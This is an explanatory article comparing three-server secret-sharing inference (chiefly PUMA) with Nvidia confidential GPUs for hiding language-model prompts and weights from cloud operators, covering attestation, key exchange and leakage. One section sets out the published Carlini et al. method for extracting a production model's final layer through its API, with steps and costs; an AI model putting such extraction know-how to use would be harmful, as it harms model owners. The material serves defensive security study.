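# Three-party secure computation versus confidential GPUs for protecting language model prompts and weights

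## What has to be kept secret, and from whom?

Private inference is the practice of running a machine-learning model on someone else's computers without letting the operator read the user's data, the model, or both. "Inference" means using a model that has already been trained. The problem is most pressing for large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models consist of billions of numbers, called weights, and few users own machines large enough to run the best of them. Users therefore send their text (the prompt) to a rented server that also holds the weights, and whoever controls that server can ordinarily read both.

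Engineers have two main remedies. Secure multi-party computation (MPC), a branch of cryptography dating from the 1980s, spreads the data over several servers so that none can read it alone. Confidential computing runs the computation inside processors that lock out the machine's operator. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, dates such processors to the early 2000s. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer the same protection.

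### One request, three parties

Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's notes to a language model with an instruction to summarize them. An AI company trained the model and does not publish it. The AI company rents its servers from a cloud company. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, assigns three roles to the participants in such a request.

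The hospital, as the data owner, wants the prompt and the answer hidden from both of the other companies. It also wants to check that the software handling the notes does not store or log them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that without such a check, the hospital still has to trust the AI company, whose program may be the one reading the notes.

The AI company, as the model owner, wants to hide the model's weights and architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) from both the cloud company and the hospital. Anyone who copies the weights and architecture can run the model without paying for it and without the company's restrictions.

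The cloud company is the service provider, and it has no secret of its own in this request. It wants a way to assure its two customers that it cannot read their secrets.

In practice, these roles are often combined or split. An AI company may own its data centre, which leaves the hospital with one counterparty instead of two. A hospital may insist on running the model in its own server room, so the notes never leave the building and only the weights are at risk. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a commercial encrypted service, lists four parties in the path of a request because it separates the software that serves the model from the company that operates the service. Protecting prompts and protecting weights are therefore separate goals, and a system can achieve one without the other.

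The hospital case is a real sales problem for the industry. *Building zero trust generative AI applications in healthcare with AWS Nitro Enclaves*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the usual arrangement as mutual trust. The hospital trusts that nobody will leak its patients' data, and the model's publisher trusts that nobody will copy the model. Neither can verify this, which AWS calls one of the main barriers to generative AI in regulated medicine. AWS sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the barrier, but its description fits the three roles well.

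### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption already covers most of the prompt's journey. The hospital's software encrypts the notes before they cross the internet, and the AI company can encrypt the weights on the cloud company's disks. (Encrypted storage does not, incidentally, release the cloud company from its legal duties. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, ZwillGen's *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016) reports, the health department treats a cloud company as a hospital's "business associate", a contractor whom the law also binds, even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key.)

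Ordinary encryption protects prompts and weights in storage and in transit, but not while the model is computing with them, when security engineers call the data "in use". A language model turns the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, and multiplies those lists by its weights, layer after layer. The server must decrypt the prompt and the weights first, because the product of two numbers encrypted in the ordinary way decrypts to nonsense.

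During those seconds the server's CPU or GPU memory holds the whole transaction in readable form. It contains the prompt, any documents the software has fetched to go with it, the full set of weights, and the answer as it grows token by token. It also contains the intermediate values, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Because these derive from the prompt, Biderman and colleagues include them with inputs and outputs among the things that neither the cloud provider nor the data centre's staff should ever see. To avoid reprocessing the entire conversation for each new token, the server also keeps a cache, which holds a set of numbers in every layer for every earlier token. This cache lasts as long as the answer takes to write, and some services keep it longer so that a repeated prompt costs less.

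In conventional hosting, the infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory, as Cohere states. The provider has this access because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers. A dishonest administrator could use the same access, as could an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. Contracts forbid administrators from misusing it and firewalls make intrusion harder, but neither gives the hospital a way to check that nobody has read its data.

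### Splitting the data among three servers

MPC lets several computers work out a result from data that none of them can read alone. It usually relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. The ICO's *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of three organisations that want to know their average spending. One that spent £10,000 splits the figure into £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, keeps one piece and gives the others away. With a language model, the hospital would split its prompt the same way, and the AI company would split its weights. Three servers under separate control would run the model on the pieces and return pieces of the answer for the hospital to reassemble.

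Cryptographers judge such a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary exchange in which the hospital and the AI company give their secrets to an incorruptible outsider, who runs the model and returns only the answer. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real exchange than in the imaginary one.

The guarantee depends on how many servers an attacker controls. An honest majority means that more than half of the computing parties do not collude, so with three servers at most one may be corrupt. Three-server designs commonly use replicated secret sharing, which splits each number into three random parts and gives each server a different two of them. One server's two parts reveal nothing about the number, but any two servers together hold all three parts. *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-party design for small neural networks, notes this about its own variant. Two colluding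 operators could therefore read the prompt and the weights while the protocol continued to run normally.

Security also depends on what a corrupt server does. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. An administrator who quietly copies the server's memory fits this description. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for instance by sending wrong numbers to spoil the answer or provoke a revealing reply. Protecting against malicious parties requires extra checks, which take computing power. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for speeding up private inference, adopts the semi-honest model and describes it as standard in the field. Readers of MPC speed figures should therefore first check which adversary the designers assumed.

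### Locking the operator out of the machine

The other remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that should prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The operating system and the hypervisor cannot access its memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The notes and the weights enter encrypted, and the program inside decrypts them and computes on plain numbers, so according to the ICO there is no loss of accuracy and no overhead from computing on encrypted data. A confidential virtual machine applies this isolation to an entire rented machine on the CPU, and a confidential GPU extends it to the chip that does most of the computation.

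Isolation is of little use to a hospital that cannot tell a real TEE from an ordinary server with a false label. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that lets a remote party check what the hardware is and what software it has loaded. The hospital's software checks the report before it sends the notes. The AI company can do the same before it hands over the key to its weights, a step known as key release.

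An attestation report identifies the program running on a server, but the report is valid even if that program writes every prompt to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the program on the server was built from it. They suggest that several parties build the program independently and compare the results.

Two other techniques use neither three servers nor trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Two-party MPC lets two computers, such as the hospital's and the AI company's, run the model jointly. Its cryptography protects each party even if the other is corrupt, when there is no honest majority. In 2023 the ICO said the most general form of homomorphic encryption was several thousand times slower than ordinary processing, and in 2025 Pattern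 Labs and Anthropic still judged homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale of AI inference.

### What the answers give away

MPC and TEEs both protect a computation while it runs, but the ICO warns that neither protects the output. For example, if two colleagues use MPC to find their average salary, the protocol reveals only the average, but each can double it and subtract their own salary to learn the other's. In the hospital's case, the output is a summary of a patient's notes, so anyone who reads it learns about the patient. The AWS demonstration, which is not for clinical use, stores every prompt and answer in a database outside the protected area, where ordinary access controls have to protect them.

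The AI company's weights leak more slowly. Every answer depends on them and so carries some information about them, and a customer may collect millions of answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) divides the resulting attacks on language models into those that copy a model's behaviour and those that recover its components.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, achieved the second kind against commercial systems. They exploited the model's last step, which multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The *l* scores for any prompt therefore have only *h* degrees of freedom, and *h* is much smaller than *l*. In the LLaMA models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192. An attacker who sends many random prompts and sets the score lists side by side gets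 a matrix *Q* = *W*·*H*, where *H* holds the unknown internal numbers. The rank of *Q*, which is its number of independent columns, grows with each prompt until it reaches *h*. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped growing at the correct value of 2,048. A standard factorisation of *Q* then yields *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Commercial services did not return full score lists, but some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could rebuild the lists by querying such services repeatedly. For under $20, they extracted the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width *h* and estimated that extracting its final matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.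 The method can extract only this final layer, not the model's many other layers.

Carlini and colleagues assumed that the service leaks nothing beyond the prompt and the answer. Even a flawless MPC protocol or TEE could guarantee no more than that, so neither would have prevented the attack. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reviews a decade of work on such attacks, beginning with simple models in 2016, and concludes that access to answers alone is enough to approximate a model or partly reconstruct it.

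A model's behaviour can be copied without such mathematics through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. The copy has its own weights but acquires some of the original's abilities worth protecting. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar charges against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic is an injured party and the agencies have a national interest in the matter, but the practice also appears in Chinese documents. A Reuters review of more than 300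 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

Keeping the hospital's prompts secret can even make this problem worse for the AI company. Anthropic recognises distillation partly by the wording of prompts, when variations on one request arrive tens of thousands of times, and partly by account details such as shared payment methods. An AI company that can't read prompts loses the first kind of evidence unless the check runs inside the protected computation.

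Some facts about the request also stay visible. Cohere concedes that an observer of its encrypted service can still see the timing and size of messages and which model the customer called. MPC reveals more to its three servers, because they must all carry out the same sequence of operations. That sequence is in effect the model's architecture, which the AI company may have wanted to hide along with the weights.

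A hospital or an AI company choosing between three-party secure computation and a confidential GPU can compare their speed, since a doctor will not wait an hour for a summary, and how many machines and how much network traffic each requires. It also needs to know which companies could read the data if they chose to, alone or together. Resistance to attack is a separate criterion, because an intruder doesn't need any company's cooperation, and the record of successful breaks is better evidence of it than a design document. The last criterion is whether each method is actually used, and the answer may differ for prompts and weights.

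## How do three servers run a language model none of them can read?

A language model mostly adds and multiplies, but every layer also uses a few other functions, such as exponentials and division. Three servers can run it on secret data if they can perform each of these operations on random pieces of the numbers and end up with random pieces of the result. Under replicated secret sharing, addition takes no communication and multiplication takes one message per server. The other functions take many more messages and account for much of the running time.

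### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

The servers calculate modulo 2ˡ, where *l* is the number of bits they use for each number. A result that reaches 2ˡ wraps around to zero, much as a clock starts again after twelve. To share a secret x, its owner picks x₀ and x₁ at random between 0 and 2ˡ − 1 and then chooses x₂ so that

x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ (mod 2ˡ)

Server 0 receives x₀ and x₁, server 1 receives x₁ and x₂, and server 2 receives x₂ and x₀.

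With *l* = 8, numbers wrap around at 256. The owner of the number 5 might split it into 200, 100 and 217, which add up to 517, or 5 plus twice 256. Server 0 holds 200 and 100. If the missing piece is 217, the secret is 5; if it is 218, the secret is 6, and so on through all 256 possibilities. Because the owner chose the pieces at random, each possibility is as likely as it was before server 0 received anything. More computing power would not help server 0's operator, because the missing information is not on the machine. But server 1 holds the 217, so anyone with access to both machines can add the three pieces and recover the 5. The same is true of any other pair of servers.

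The servers can add two secrets without sending each other anything. Suppose the secret 5 has the pieces 200, 100 and 217, and the secret 7 has the pieces 50, 90 and 123. Each server adds the matching pieces it holds, and the results are 250, 190 and 84 (217 + 123 is 340, which wraps around to 84). These sum to 524, which is 12 modulo 256. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public constant without communicating.

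Multiplying two secrets is harder, because (x₀ + x₁ + x₂)·(y₀ + y₁ + y₂) expands into nine products, and somebody has to hold both factors of each. This is why every server gets two pieces. Server i computes

zᵢ = xᵢ·yᵢ + xᵢ₊₁·yᵢ + xᵢ·yᵢ₊₁

and between them the three servers cover all nine products exactly once. With one piece each, no server could have computed x₀·y₁.

Each server now has only one piece of the result and needs a second from its neighbour before the next multiplication. Sending zᵢ unmasked would leak information. Server 2 already holds x₀ = 200 and y₀ = 50, so if it received z₀ = 232, it could subtract x₀·y₀ to get 50·x₁ + 200·y₁ = 216 (mod 256), an equation relating x₁ and y₁, the two pieces it is not supposed to see. Each server therefore adds a random mask to zᵢ before sending it, and the three masks sum to zero.

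| | Pieces of 5 | Pieces of 7 | zᵢ | Mask | Masked piece | Sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 0 | 200, 100 | 50, 90 | 232 | 17 | 249 | Server 2 |
| Server 1 | 100, 217 | 90, 123 | 126 | 90 | 216 | Server 0 |
| Server 2 | 217, 200 | 123, 50 | 189 | 149 | 82 | Server 1 |

The unmasked pieces 232, 126 and 189 add up to 547, which is 35 modulo 256, and the masked pieces have the same sum. After the exchange, server 0 holds 249 and 216, server 1 holds 216 and 82, and server 2 holds 82 and 249. Each server again holds two of the three pieces, as it did at the start, so the servers can begin the next operation.

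The masks need no messages of their own. In *PraxiMLP*, the servers pass random seeds around the circle once, at setup, so that each ends up with two of the three. From then on a server can stretch its two seeds into two long streams of random-looking numbers and use the difference between them as its mask. Each stream appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel. (Here the guarantee does rest on computing power, since an attacker who could predict the streams could remove the masks.)

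The same rules work for single bits, with the logical operations XOR and AND in place of addition and multiplication. *High-Throughput Semi-Honest Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (Araki, Furukawa and colleagues, 2016) reduced the traffic to one bit per server for each AND and none for XOR. Three 20-core machines running this protocol performed over 1.3 million encryptions per second with AES, a standard cipher. The basic arithmetic is therefore fast, at least for a computation made entirely of simple logical steps.

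### PUMA

Dong, Lu and colleagues at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, applied this arithmetic to whole language models in *PUMA* (2023). The enlarged journal version (2025) added speech and image models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security assurance for hosted models, credits PUMA with the first test of a model with 7 billion weights under secure computation.

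PUMA uses the same arrangement as the hospital example, with a model owner, a client and three computing servers. The model owner splits the weights once and can reuse the pieces for any number of requests, while the client splits the token numbers of each new text. Dong and colleagues want each server hosted by a different cloud vendor, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One organisation may also play two roles, so the AI company could run one server itself as long as it does not control a second.

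The security claim covers a semi-honest adversary who controls at most one server. For each server, there must be a simulator, a program that takes only that server's input and output and produces a fake record of the run. If no efficient test can tell the fake record from the real one, the server's operator learns nothing from the real messages that they could not have produced from that server's input and output. Dong and colleagues prove this for their new building blocks, assuming the older ones they rely on are secure. Every layer of the model takes and returns numbers in the same split form, so the servers can chain any number of layers without revealing anything in between.

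Keeping the prompt secret adds work from the model's first step. Ordinarily a server takes a token's number, say 4,512, and reads row 4,512 of a table that has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In PUMA no server may learn which row the client wants, because that would reveal the token. The servers instead compare the hidden token number with every entry in the vocabulary. Each comparison produces a hidden bit, which is 1 for the matching entry and 0 for all the others. The servers multiply each row by its bit and add up the results, which leaves only the row the client wants. For a LLaMA model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, looking up one token takes 32,000 comparisons.

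An earlier system, MPCFormer, avoided this by having the client prepare the list of zeros and a single one. That takes less computation, but engineers must move the lookup out of each model to the client's side. Dong and colleagues accepted the extra comparisons so that PUMA could load published models as they are.

### Through one layer

After the lookup, each token's list of numbers passes through the model's layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part lets tokens use information from one another. It multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to each other token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions.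 The feed-forward part then treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a weight matrix, applies a curved function such as GELU to every number, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. A step called LayerNorm keeps the numbers in a steady range.

Most of the arithmetic is in the matrix products, which secret sharing can compute with little communication. Each entry in the result is a long sum of products. A server can add up its zᵢ for the entire sum before masking, so it sends one number per entry, however long the sum. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes almost 17 million multiplications, yet each server sends only 4,096 numbers, about 33 kilobytes at 64 bits each.

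The weights and intermediate values are fractions, though, and the protocol handles only whole numbers. PUMA stores a fraction by multiplying it by 2¹⁸ and rounding, usually in a 64-bit number, with the upper half of the range representing negative values. So 1.5 becomes 393,216 and 2.25 becomes 589,824. Their product carries the factor 2¹⁸ twice, so the servers divide it by 2¹⁸, a step called truncation, to get 884,736, which represents 3.375. Without truncation, the third multiplication in a row would produce 72 fractional bits, too many for a 64-bit number.

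The servers cannot truncate a number by shortening their own pieces of it. If they try to divide the 5 that its owner split into 200, 100 and 217 by 4, dividing each piece and rounding down gives 50, 25 and 54, which sum to 129 instead of 1. The original pieces summed to 5 only after wrapping around 256 twice, and a quarter of that surplus 512, or 128, is still in the new sum. To truncate correctly, all three servers must exchange messages. PUMA's version returns either the right whole number or one that is off by 1, an error of about 0.000004 in the fraction it represents.

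Softmax is where the protocol slows down. For each token, the servers first find the largest score, which takes comparisons, and subtract it from all the others, which they can do locally. Every score is now zero or negative. Next comes the exponential, which no combination of a few additions and multiplications gives exactly. PUMA uses the approximation

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/32)³²

which takes five squarings, one after another. For scores below −14 it puts zero, since e⁻¹⁴ is too small for 18 fractional bits to represent, and finding those scores takes another comparison. The servers then add up the exponentials, compute one reciprocal of the total, and multiply every exponential by it.

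In the feed-forward part, GELU sends strongly negative numbers to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. PUMA uses 0 below −4, the number itself above 3, and two polynomials in between, switching from one to the other at −1.95. The three servers can't run only the formula for a number's range, as an ordinary program would, because the choice of formula would reveal roughly how large the number is. Instead, they compare every number with all three boundaries, evaluate both polynomials for it, and use the hidden results of the comparisons to cancel everything but the right answer.

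### Why comparisons take so long

A processor can compare two numbers in a fraction of a nanosecond, but three servers that hold the numbers in pieces must exchange messages to do it. To find out whether a hidden number is negative, they need its top bit, which no server can read from its own pieces. That bit depends on whether the lower bits produce a carry when the pieces are added, which depends in turn on the bits below those. The servers usually convert the number into separately hidden bits and compute the carries with AND operations. Each AND whose input depends on an earlier AND has to wait for the earlier one's messages.

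Cryptographers count these waits in rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next can start. For *l*-bit numbers, working through the carries bit by bit takes a number of rounds proportional to *l*, while a better arrangement of the circuit takes a number proportional to log₂ *l*. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Falcon, an older three-server system that protects against malicious parties, takes 9 + 4·log₂ *l* rounds to test a number's sign, or 29 rounds for 32-bit numbers. Mosformer's own protocol, which also resists malicious servers, takes 18 rounds for numbers of any length.

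The wait depends on the distance between the servers. On the slower of the two networks that Dong and colleagues used for their smaller models, a message and its reply took 10 milliseconds. Twenty-nine one-way exchanges would then take about 0.15 seconds, even if the messages were tiny. The servers can test thousands of numbers in the same 29 rounds, so the delay builds up when each step needs the result of the one before, as in softmax. Finding the largest of 64 scores takes six successive sets of comparisons, arranged like a knockout tournament, and the squarings and the reciprocal come after that. The servers repeat this sequence in every layer. They also repeat it for every token of the answer, because the model cannot begin a token until it has the previous one.

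These functions also use a lot of bandwidth. Dong and colleagues measured 54.5 megabytes of traffic for GELU on a table of 128 × 1,024 numbers, or more than 400 bytes per number. For a plain multiplication, each server sends 8 bytes.

The share of running time spent on such steps depends on the system and the network. Cheng and colleagues found that comparisons took about half the running time of Privformer, another three-server system, on a local network and over 80% on a wide-area one. Privformer uses Falcon's comparison, which is slow because it protects against malicious servers, so the share in PUMA is probably smaller. In *DegreeSpar* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues timed an image model under two-party computation and attributed about 250 of 373 seconds to functions such as softmax and GELU. Their matrix products ran under homomorphic encryption, so the ratio does not carry over directly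 to three servers. When Dong and colleagues cut the traffic of softmax and GELU, running time fell by less than traffic did, because the processors still had large matrices to multiply. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a system that speeds up these steps, likewise describes secret sharing as efficient for large matrix products but inefficient for rescaling, exponentials, reciprocals and normalization, which the model uses repeatedly.

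PUMA's best-known result is generating one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, in under five minutes. The test used three machines rented from a single provider, Alibaba Cloud, with a round trip of 0.15 milliseconds between them. That is a reasonable way to test the software, but servers at three rival cloud companies would probably be farther apart, so every round of communication would take longer.

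### Does the model still give the same answers?

The approximations changed the models' test scores only slightly. Dong and colleagues compared PUMA with ordinary execution on three versions of BERT, a family of text-classifying models from 2018 and 2019, using three standard language tests. The largest gap was on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where one model's score fell by 0.011, from 0.629 to 0.618. Another model scored slightly higher under PUMA on the same test, 0.690 against 0.686, as one would expect if the differences were mostly rounding noise.

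Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. The smallest of three tested versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from 2019, scored 16.284 both in ordinary execution and under PUMA. The largest went from 10.142 in ordinary execution to 10.161 under PUMA, and LLaMA-7B went from 14.593 to 14.528. In one example, LLaMA-7B under PUMA also produced the same words as the ordinary model for more than 20 tokens.

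Summaries, which the hospital wants, came out a little worse. With T5-Small, a small text-generating model, a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries dropped from 0.237 to 0.224. Differences of this size are hard to interpret because most tests used only 100 examples, and the LLaMA-7B test used 50 short passages. None of this suggests that secret sharing makes a model noticeably less capable, but there is less evidence for larger models. According to *From Models to Services*, most evaluations of cryptographic inference still stop at models about the size of BERT, and current commercial models are far larger.

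Keeping close to the original functions seems to matter. MPCFormer replaced softmax and GELU with formulas that are much easier to compute, and needed retraining to recover the lost accuracy. It also replaced LayerNorm with a simpler step. When Dong and colleagues made only the LayerNorm change to a BERT model, without retraining it, its score on the grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

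### What the operators can still see

PUMA hides the values of the weights but, like other MPC systems, not the model's architecture. The hospital also reveals some information. *FESC* (2026), a two-party design for long documents, specifies what its security proof leaves public, including the length of the text, the dimensions of every table of numbers, and the sizes and timing of messages. PUMA's three servers can see the same items. They can also count the tokens in the answer, because each token takes another pass through the model. They cannot learn about the words from how long a pass takes, because they carry out the same steps for every prompt of a given length, including all the formulas whose results they cancel.

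*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) warns that text lengths and table dimensions can identify a request, that the timing of requests may match outside events, and that the number of requests may reveal a firm's business activity. In an ordinary service, the provider also knows who is asking because the client logs in. An operator who can't read a hospital's notes might still notice that it sends an unusually long set of them at two o'clock every night. The hospital could pad its notes to a standard length, but the servers would have to process the padding as if it were text.

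Shortcuts that depend on the prompt need similar care. Cai and colleagues speed up their system by dropping unimportant tokens partway through the model. If the number dropped varied with the text, an observer could learn something about the text from it. The researchers therefore fix in advance how many tokens each layer keeps. The protocol sorts and selects the tokens in hidden form, so the operator sees how many remain but not which ones.

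## How does a confidential GPU keep the cloud operator out?

Unlike the servers in three-party computation, a confidential GPU computes on readable data, so its security depends on keeping everyone else out of the memory that holds the data. The cloud company still owns the machine and can switch it off, but it should not be able to read that memory, intercept data on the wires inside the server or change the software unnoticed.

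Nvidia publishes overviews of how its GPUs keep the cloud operator out but keeps most of the details private. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design by logging the traffic between Nvidia's driver and an H100, reading the open-source parts of the driver, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents.

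### Starting a machine the operator can't read

In the reference design in Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the AI company supplies a virtual machine image before the hospital sends anything. The image contains an operating system and the program that serves the model. The company supplies the weights separately, as encrypted files. The cloud company launches the image on a server whose CPU supports confidential virtual machines, such as one with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

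The CPU gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back, so readable data exists only inside the CPU chip. The hypervisor never has the key, and a technician who taps the memory modules finds only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would still let the operator tamper with memory, for instance by replacing a page with an older copy. The hardware therefore also has to detect replayed, corrupted or rearranged memory. For this reason, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over AMD's older SEV, which encrypts memory without that protection.

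As the virtual machine starts, the CPU also measures it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The CPU later signs this fingerprint so that anyone can check what software it loaded.

### The GPU's firewall

The cloud company uses its hypervisor to put the GPU into confidential mode, even though the mode is meant to keep the company out. Attestation later reveals whether it did so. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney, 2023), describes how the change takes effect only after a reset. During the reset, the GPU blocks all access to its memory until it has erased what the previous customer left there.

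Several small processors inside the GPU then start in a fixed order. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the next, the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The Secure Processor, or SEC2, starts after that. If an operator has modified the firmware, it fails the signature check and does not run. According to an Nvidia talk, the Foundation Security Processor switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but according to the patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues think security is the same either way, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

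In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". The GPU's computing cores can work there at full speed, but once a core has accessed the region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it. Circuits called copy engines encrypt data as they move it out of the region. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't leak the hospital's notes into memory that the operator can read. Nvidia adapted the idea from an older feature that prevents decoded films in GPU memory from being copied.

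A firewall on the PCIe link, the connection between CPU and GPU, blocks outside access to the GPU. Ordinarily an administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and its registers, the small stores that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as the administrator and trying to read all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 8% of the reads returned values and most of the rest returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still gave a value. Nvidia says some registers must stay visible for managing the card, but it has not published what these 1,042 do, though the researchers asked it to.

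Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians reach the hardware even when the main system is down. In confidential mode, the H100 reports little to this controller beyond the card's general health. It also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging chips.

The GPU also turns off its performance counters, because counts of memory accesses or operations could reveal what a program is doing. Engineers working inside the virtual machine can't use the counters either. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one of Nvidia's usual timing functions could return negative durations, and that Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, ran but recorded nothing about the GPU's work. Nvidia provides a separate developer mode with the counters on. The attestation report shows when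 a GPU is in that mode, so a customer can refuse to send it secrets.

### Forty-four keys

The virtual machine and the GPU can now each protect the data inside them, but everything that passes between them crosses the PCIe link, where the operator could intercept it. They need a shared key to encrypt this traffic, and they have to establish it over that same link.

The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret. In an example with small numbers, both sides know the public numbers 23 and 5. The driver picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The GPU picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. The driver then raises 10 to the 7th power, the GPU cubes 17, and both divide by 23 to get the remainder 14. The shared number is never sent over the link, and with numbers of realistic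 size, an eavesdropper who has recorded both messages cannot feasibly compute it.

The two sides derive separate keys for different jobs from the resulting master secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on the H100. Six protect traffic to and from the GPU System Processor, and six protect traffic to and from SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines. Each engine has one pair of keys for ordinary programs and another for the operating system's kernel, with one key in each pair for each direction.

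The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to every message, and the receiver recomputes the tag with its copy of the key. If the operator has changed even a single bit, the tags differ and decryption fails. Both sides also number their messages and use the number in the encryption. If the operator records a valid message and resends it later, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has advanced.

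During the key exchange, the hypervisor could still pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, and agree on a different key with each. The virtual machine therefore needs proof that it is exchanging keys with a real GPU.

### Checking the evidence, releasing the key

Each H100 leaves the factory with a private key burned into it. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies of the private one. Certificates link this device key to Nvidia's root certificate, much as a website's certificate leads back to an authority that the browser trusts. At each full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from its burned-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign its attestation reports.

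The check then runs in several steps:

1. A verification program in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. Three come from the driver, which might itself be compromised, so the program replaces the root certificate with its own copy.
2. It checks every signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU must include in its signed report. An old report, recorded when the GPU was in a good state, would contain the wrong number.
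4. It compares the report's 64 records, which cover firmware and settings, with a signed list of correct values that Nvidia publishes for each version.
5. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, and programs can start using it.

Customers can also use a verifier that Nvidia runs as an online service. They then don't have to maintain the software themselves, but they have to rely on another Nvidia system.

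The AI company needs evidence about the CPU as well as the GPU, because the operator could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and copy the weights before they reached the GPU. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a bundle containing the GPU's report and the CPU's signed measurements of the virtual machine. The virtual machine handles all the sensitive data before and after the GPU does, so anyone who breaks into it can take all that data, however good the GPU's defences are. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP.

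The AI company's key service then checks the evidence against a policy, which might accept only one version of the virtual machine on specified hardware with debugging off. If the evidence satisfies the policy, the service sends the decryption key for the weights into the virtual machine. Otherwise the weights on the cloud company's disk stay encrypted, even though the machine is running. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

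### From encrypted weights to encrypted answer

The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, which the GPU cannot read. To transfer them, it uses a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, which is an area of ordinary memory that both can reach and the operator can read. The CPU encrypts a block of weights with one of the copy-engine keys and writes it to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the block across the PCIe link, checks its tag and decrypts it into the protected region. Results take the same route in reverse.

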